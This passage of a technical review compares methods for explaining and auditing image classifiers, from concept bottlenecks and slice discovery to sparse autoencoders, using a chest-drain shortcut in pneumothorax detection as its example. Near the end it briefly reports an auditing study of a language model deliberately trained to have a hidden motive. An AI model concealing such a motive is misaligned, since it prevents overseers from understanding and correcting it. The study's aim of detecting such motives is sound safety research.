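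Comparing a map with a doctor's markings doesn't show whether the map is faithful either. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a map can fit the marked area without being faithful, and that a faithful map can miss the area if the model relies on context. For example, a correct map of the drain would poorly match a radiologist's outline of the collapsed lung. Research summarised in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also finds that different measures of faithfulness agree poorly with one another. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a theoretical result that, without stronger assumptions about the model, a large positive attribution doesn't establish that a feature matters.

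The classifier misses the untreated patients because they have no drain, and a saliency map can't highlight something that isn't in the image. A VAE that encodes the drain could add one to the X-ray and show the probability rising. But if the VAE doesn't encode the drain, the saliency map is the better tool, at least for the treated patients.

### Concepts chosen in advance

A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether concepts chosen by people are present, then computes the class from those predictions alone. For the X-rays, the concepts might include "chest drain", "visible lung edge" and "enlarged heart". A person can change a predicted concept and see how the class probabilities change. If changing "chest drain" from 1 to 0 lowers the probability of pneumothorax from 0.9 to 0.3, the model relies on the drain.

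This resembles moving along an axis in a jointly trained VAE, except that the axis has a name from the start. Like a joint model, a concept model explains its own predictions, not those of a classifier already in use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) notes that one can build a concept model on top of an existing network, but the concept layer is still an addition to that network.

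The names require labels, which a person or another model has to supply for the training images. If nobody lists the drain, the model could still use it as evidence for "visible lung edge", since the two often occur together. The explanation would then look medically sensible but hide the shortcut. An unsupervised VAE might reveal a factor that nobody thought to list, though a person would still have to recognise it in the decoded images.

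### Training examples as explanations

Another way to explain a prediction is to show similar training examples. The trust rule of Bhushan and colleagues already uses such examples to decide whether to accept a prediction. *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) builds the search for similar examples into the classifier. In its main design, two branches share their early layers, and one predicts the class while the other predicts the index of the input image in the training set. Training minimises the sum of the two classification losses. For a new image, the highest-scoring indices identify the training images that the network treats as most similar.

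For the treated patient, the network might return five training X-rays of pneumothorax, all with drains. A radiologist might notice the drains, but all five patients would also have collapsed lungs, so the examples alone can't show which shared feature produced the prediction.

The version that looks for examples within the predicted class correctly classified 99.08% of MNIST digits, 83.16% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 37.14% of CIFAR-100 photographs. Kayyam and colleagues say they didn't optimise heavily for accuracy. On all three data sets, the second branch gave the right number for more than 98% of training images.

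That measures memory, though, and doesn't show that the retrieved images influenced the prediction. A direct test would remove them from the training set, retrain the network and check whether the prediction changes. The retrieved images also don't always match the predicted class. With a network trained on 30% of the MNIST images, the class branch was right on 98.87% of test digits, but the top-ranked training image had the right class for only 79.72%. So for at least 19% of the digits, the network predicted the right class but retrieved an image of a different digit.

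The second branch needs an output for every training image it has to recognise. In the one-branch version for 60,000 digits, the last layer has about 123 million of the network's 129 million parameters. Using only a chosen subset of the training images reduces the number of parameters, but the network cannot retrieve the images left out.

Memorisation also creates a privacy risk. The second branch's confidence separated training images from test images almost perfectly, and Kayyam and colleagues present this as a useful way to check whether an image was in the training set. With a medical classifier, someone who had a patient's X-ray could use the same check to find out whether that patient's data was used in training.

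Kayyam and colleagues also attach both branches to the decoder of a VAE, so each generated image comes with the training images it most resembles. This could help a person judge whether a generated X-ray is realistic or a near copy of one of them.

### Static maps and the LAPEX study

t-SNE and the similar method UMAP draw many inputs as dots on a plane. Fitted to the activations of the pneumothorax classifier, such a map might show the X-rays with drains as one cluster and most of the missed cases outside it. But these methods normally provide no way to turn a point on the plane back into an image. A person can examine the X-rays in the data set, but can't see what an X-ray in a gap would look like.

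Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, tested whether a decoder helps people with this. Their system, LAPEX, fits a post hoc β-VAE to a classifier's training images and shows the encoded images as a scatter plot. Users can add a grid of decoded points, coloured by the classifier's prediction for each decoded image. They can also use a slider to gradually turn the image at one grid point into the image at another, or display generated images between selected examples. Another overlay divides the plane into triangles between examples and colours each triangle by the prediction at its centre.

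The study compared the VAE system with a static t-SNE map that had the same layout. Each of sixteen computer scientists used both systems, one with MNIST digits and the other with Fashion-MNIST clothing, in a balanced order. The VAE for digits had two latent variables and β = 16. The VAE for clothing had β = 8 and 16 latent variables, which the system projected onto two dimensions with principal component analysis, a linear method.

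Participants first had to draw the boundary between two classes on the map and explain why it was there. Their scores didn't differ significantly between the systems, although Vanbrabant and colleagues write in a later design guideline that people did better with t-SNE. The evidence for a difference in confidence is clearer. The eight people who used t-SNE second reported a median confidence of 5 out of 5 with t-SNE and 4 with LAPEX. Vanbrabant and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to t-SNE's cleaner clusters, which they warn can also lead to overconfidence.

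In the second task, participants had to work out how an image of one class would have to change for the classifier to predict another. The average score rose from 63% with t-SNE to 90% with LAPEX. The difference is statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 52 percentage points, and Vanbrabant and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. In the interviews, ten of the 16 participants named image morphing as the most useful difference.

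In the third task, people ranked three pairs of classes by similarity, and the choice of system made no significant difference. They did better on clothing than on digits with either system.

In the last task, participants ranked three regions of the map by how much they trusted the classifier there. One region was empty, one contained several overlapping classes, and one contained a single class. With LAPEX, nine of the 16 participants ranked the empty region higher than they had with t-SNE. Five moved it above the overlapping region, and four moved it above the region with a single class. The grid filled the empty region with generated images that the classifier classified confidently, and people trusted these more than real data. Vanbrabant and colleagues treat this as a failure of the interface. They recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far each is from the nearest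 real one.

The questionnaires showed little overall difference between t-SNE and LAPEX. On scales from 0 to 1, median satisfaction was 0.76 with t-SNE and 0.74 with LAPEX, and median trust was 0.81 and 0.83, respectively. People who used LAPEX first tended to rate t-SNE lower, often because they missed LAPEX's morphing.

The two systems differed in more than the decoder. The t-SNE map used the classifier's output layer, where training has already pushed the classes apart, while the VAE used the images, so the cleaner boundaries may come from the choice of data and not from t-SNE. The second task also involved changes between images, which only LAPEX could display. A fairer test of the decoder would use the same latent space in both systems and show generated images in only one.

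Vanbrabant and colleagues warn that their VAE map is "not a faithful representation of the classifier's decision space". The predictions come from the real classifier, but the images come from the decoder, and the coloured outlines around the classes are not decision boundaries. In one passage, they guarantee that images generated between two data points stay within a relevant part of the data, but they withdraw this guarantee in their section on limitations. They are right to do so, because Theobald and colleagues found unrealistic digits between classes.

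As one safeguard, they train several VAEs and select one by comparing how often the classifier gives a reconstruction the same prediction as the original, along with other measures of quality. For the pneumothorax classifier, a VAE that erased the drains would do badly on this test, because the predictions for treated patients would change.

### Slice discovery

Slice discovery searches for error slices, which are groups of real, labelled inputs that share some property and that the classifier misclassifies unusually often. This search makes it the closest alternative to a reliability map. But slice discovery often uses the errors to form the groups, so a slice's error rate needs to be checked on new data.

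Two early methods date from 2022. Spotlight searches for dense regions where a classifier's loss is high, but doesn't describe what the inputs there have in common. Domino represents images with CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in the same space, and can therefore retrieve a caption for each slice. To form the slices, it gives each image the score

$$\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(u\,|\,S_j)\,\bigl[P(y\,|\,S_j)\,P(\hat y\,|\,S_j)\bigr]^{\gamma}$$

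and chooses the slices $S_j$ that maximise the product of the scores over all images. Here $u$ is the image's position in the CLIP space, $y$ the true label and $\hat y$ the prediction. At $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary clustering by appearance. A larger $\gamma$ favours slices whose members share the same label and the same prediction, such as pneumothorax cases that the classifier missed.

*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino with radiology reports and scanner metadata. The method treats the classifier as a black box. It describes a slice with words that appear more often in the texts of the misclassified images than in those of correctly classified images from the same class.

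They tested it by planting three kinds of failure in chest X-ray classifiers, with 100 rounds of training for each. This test is broader than the single brightness fault that Speth and colleagues clustered in detail. One failure closely resembles the running example, with the direction reversed. Supporting devices such as tubes were more common in the training images without pneumothorax, so the classifier tended to miss pneumothorax in patients who also had a device.

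The score was Precision@10, the share of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the planted group. For the pneumothorax failure, it was 0.567 with images alone and 0.638 with images and metadata. The baseline, the group's share of all errors without clustering, was 0.472. Words such as "tube" and "line" correctly indicated the devices.

The second failure came from a shortage of lateral views in the training data for enlarged hearts. Images alone scored 0.621 and metadata alone 0.909, against a baseline of 0.301. The metadata records the view, which makes its high score less impressive. For the third failure, Liu and colleagues gave 30% of the images in one group wrong labels. Images alone then scored 0.667, about the same as the baseline of 0.672, while combining images, reports and metadata lowered the score to 0.513. Adding information can therefore make slice discovery worse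 than looking at all the errors together.

These scores also favour the method, because Liu and colleagues allowed up to five slices and reported the one with the highest Precision@10. Someone auditing a real classifier doesn't know the right answer, so they would have to examine all five.

In the running example, the method might find the slice but fail to explain it. The method looks for words that are more frequent, but the missed patients have no drain, so "drain" would be less frequent in their reports than in those of the patients the classifier found. An auditor would also have to check the words that are less frequent.

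The method in *CB-SLICE* avoids separate descriptions by finding slices in a concept bottleneck model. It first selects the concepts with the most influence on the class among the misclassified images. If the model gives concept $i$ a probability $\hat c_i$, the influence is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\right) + \hat c_i\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\right)$$

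where $\hat y$ is the original class distribution and the other two distributions result from setting the concept to 0 or 1. Suppose the model gives "chest drain" a probability of 0.8 and pneumothorax a probability of 0.7. If the probability of pneumothorax changes to 0.2 without the drain and to 0.8 with it, the two divergences are 0.53 and 0.03 nats, so the influence is about 0.13. A concept that doesn't affect the class has an influence of zero.

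The method then clusters the misclassified images by their scores for the selected concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with earlier methods on four data sets with known error slices. With jointly trained concept models, CB-SLICE had a Precision@10 of 0.83 on Waterbirds, where the background misleads the classifier, and Domino had 0.62. On MNIST-Sum, where the task is to add two digits, CB-SLICE scored 1.00 and Domino 0.41. The gap was smaller on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, where CB-SLICE scored 0.91, Domino 0.86 and another method 0.84. Spotlight scored between 0 and 0.25 across all the data sets and models.

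CB-SLICE has a large advantage in this comparison because its concepts include the properties that define the known slices. On Waterbirds, the concept labels cover the background, and on MNIST-Sum they include the red colour that the researchers added. The results show that CB-SLICE works well when somebody has already listed the relevant property. Unlike Domino, it also can't analyse a classifier that has no concept layer.

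Even so, its descriptions can correct an overly simple explanation of a failure. The model correctly classified about 80% of the land birds photographed on water, so the background alone didn't explain the errors. In one slice of misclassified land birds, the model wrongly predicted "medium size", a trait that goes with water birds about 94% of the time. In a slice from a digit-addition task, the model systematically misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6.

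Some slices contain images for which the model predicts all the important concepts correctly but still gets the class wrong. Konforti and colleagues found that these often involve concept combinations that were rare in training. Pneumothorax without a drain could be such a combination, so this method might describe the missed patients better than a search for frequent words would.

Clusters and lists of concepts are less suitable for failures that depend on how things are arranged, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a car. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to propose such failures in words, then checks whether errors become more common as an image region fits the description better. On the paper's object detection benchmark, which contains failures defined by experts, the method had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. A VAE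 search produces images first and leaves the description to a person. GH-ESD starts from descriptions, so it can't find a failure that neither the models' general knowledge nor the sampled images suggest.

### Failures that a latent space can hide

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) argues that clustering in a classifier's latent space can hide the causes of failure. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as a scanner's noise pattern. If such a difference still causes errors, the latent space may contain little trace of it, and no clustering there would reveal it.

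The argument also applies to a VAE, which tends to smooth away fine noise. X-rays from a noisy scanner could therefore fall in the same cells of a reliability map as clean ones.

Their alternative forms the groups from the spatial frequencies in each X-ray, without a classifier or a VAE. They separate these frequencies with a Fourier transform. Low frequencies correspond to broad shapes, and high ones to fine detail and noise. Averaging the strength at each frequency over all directions gives a curve for each image, and they group images whose curves have a similar shape. Images that don't fit into any group of at least ten form a separate set of outliers.

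They trained classifiers for three diseases on X-rays from one source and tested them on X-rays from three others. The AUC was lower on the outliers than on the whole test set in seven of the nine combinations of disease and test source, and higher in the other two. The average absolute difference between the outliers' AUC and the overall AUC was 0.103, compared with 0.077 and 0.053 for images that two existing out-of-distribution detectors picked out.

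For fluid around the lungs in one of the test sets, the AUC was 0.835 overall but 0.645 on the worst group. Dividing the same images by age, sex or view gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, so checking only these usual groups would not have revealed the problem. This comparison covers only one of the nine combinations, and its drop was among the largest.

Halimi and colleagues don't compare their groups with latent clusters, so their central argument remains untested. Someone could test it by clustering the same X-rays in a VAE's latent space and in the classifier's, then comparing the resulting groups' error rates. The cause of the errors in the groups they found is also unclear, because neither visible features nor patient data readily explained them.

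In the running example, their method would probably miss the drain, because a thin object contributes little to an average over the whole image. But it might separate images taken with portable scanners from those taken with fixed ones. If patients with drains are mostly those too ill to leave their beds, the two groups could still differ in error rate, and an auditor might then attribute the errors to the scanner rather than the drain.

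### Sparse autoencoders and activations as text

A sparse autoencoder looks for structure in a model's activations instead of in its inputs. If $h$ is the list of activations in one layer, it approximates $h$ as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a non-negative strength $f_i$. A common training loss is

$$\Bigl\| h - b - \sum_i f_i\,d_i \Bigr\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where $b$ is a constant offset. The second term keeps most strengths at zero. At $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, a feature with strength 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so it is worth using only if it reduces the squared error by more than that.

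A VAE might describe every X-ray with values for the same 16 factors, nearly all of them nonzero. A sparse autoencoder might have 16,000 features, of which 50 are active for any one X-ray. The VAE's factors describe how X-rays vary, whether or not the classifier responds to that variation, while the sparse autoencoder's features describe what the classifier represents at one layer. Researchers hope that a feature used for only a few inputs will have one recognisable meaning, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

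If the pneumothorax classifier represents the drain, one feature of a sparse autoencoder might be active on nearly all X-rays with a drain and few others. One could then set that feature to zero, pass the altered activations through the rest of the network and see whether the predicted probability of pneumothorax falls. Without that step, the feature shows that the classifier represents the drain but not that it uses the drain, and ClaDec's reconstructions have the same limitation. A sparse autoencoder produces activations rather than images, so people usually learn what a feature means by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

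Researchers have recently begun to explain language models' activations with sentences instead of lists of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains an autoencoder whose code is text. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a description, and another copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

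Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that the company had trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors who had the new tool but not the model's training data uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without the tool did so in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the model's input text. People can check such a detail against the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The meaning of a VAE's axes is uncertain for a similar reason. The tool also takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation.

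Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version of another tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses a linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. Neither tool can be used directly on an X-ray classifier that has no language output, though one could train a separate language model to describe the classifier's activations.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work by breaking them into components. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is the concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as they do more of their reasoning internally. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier,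 from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).
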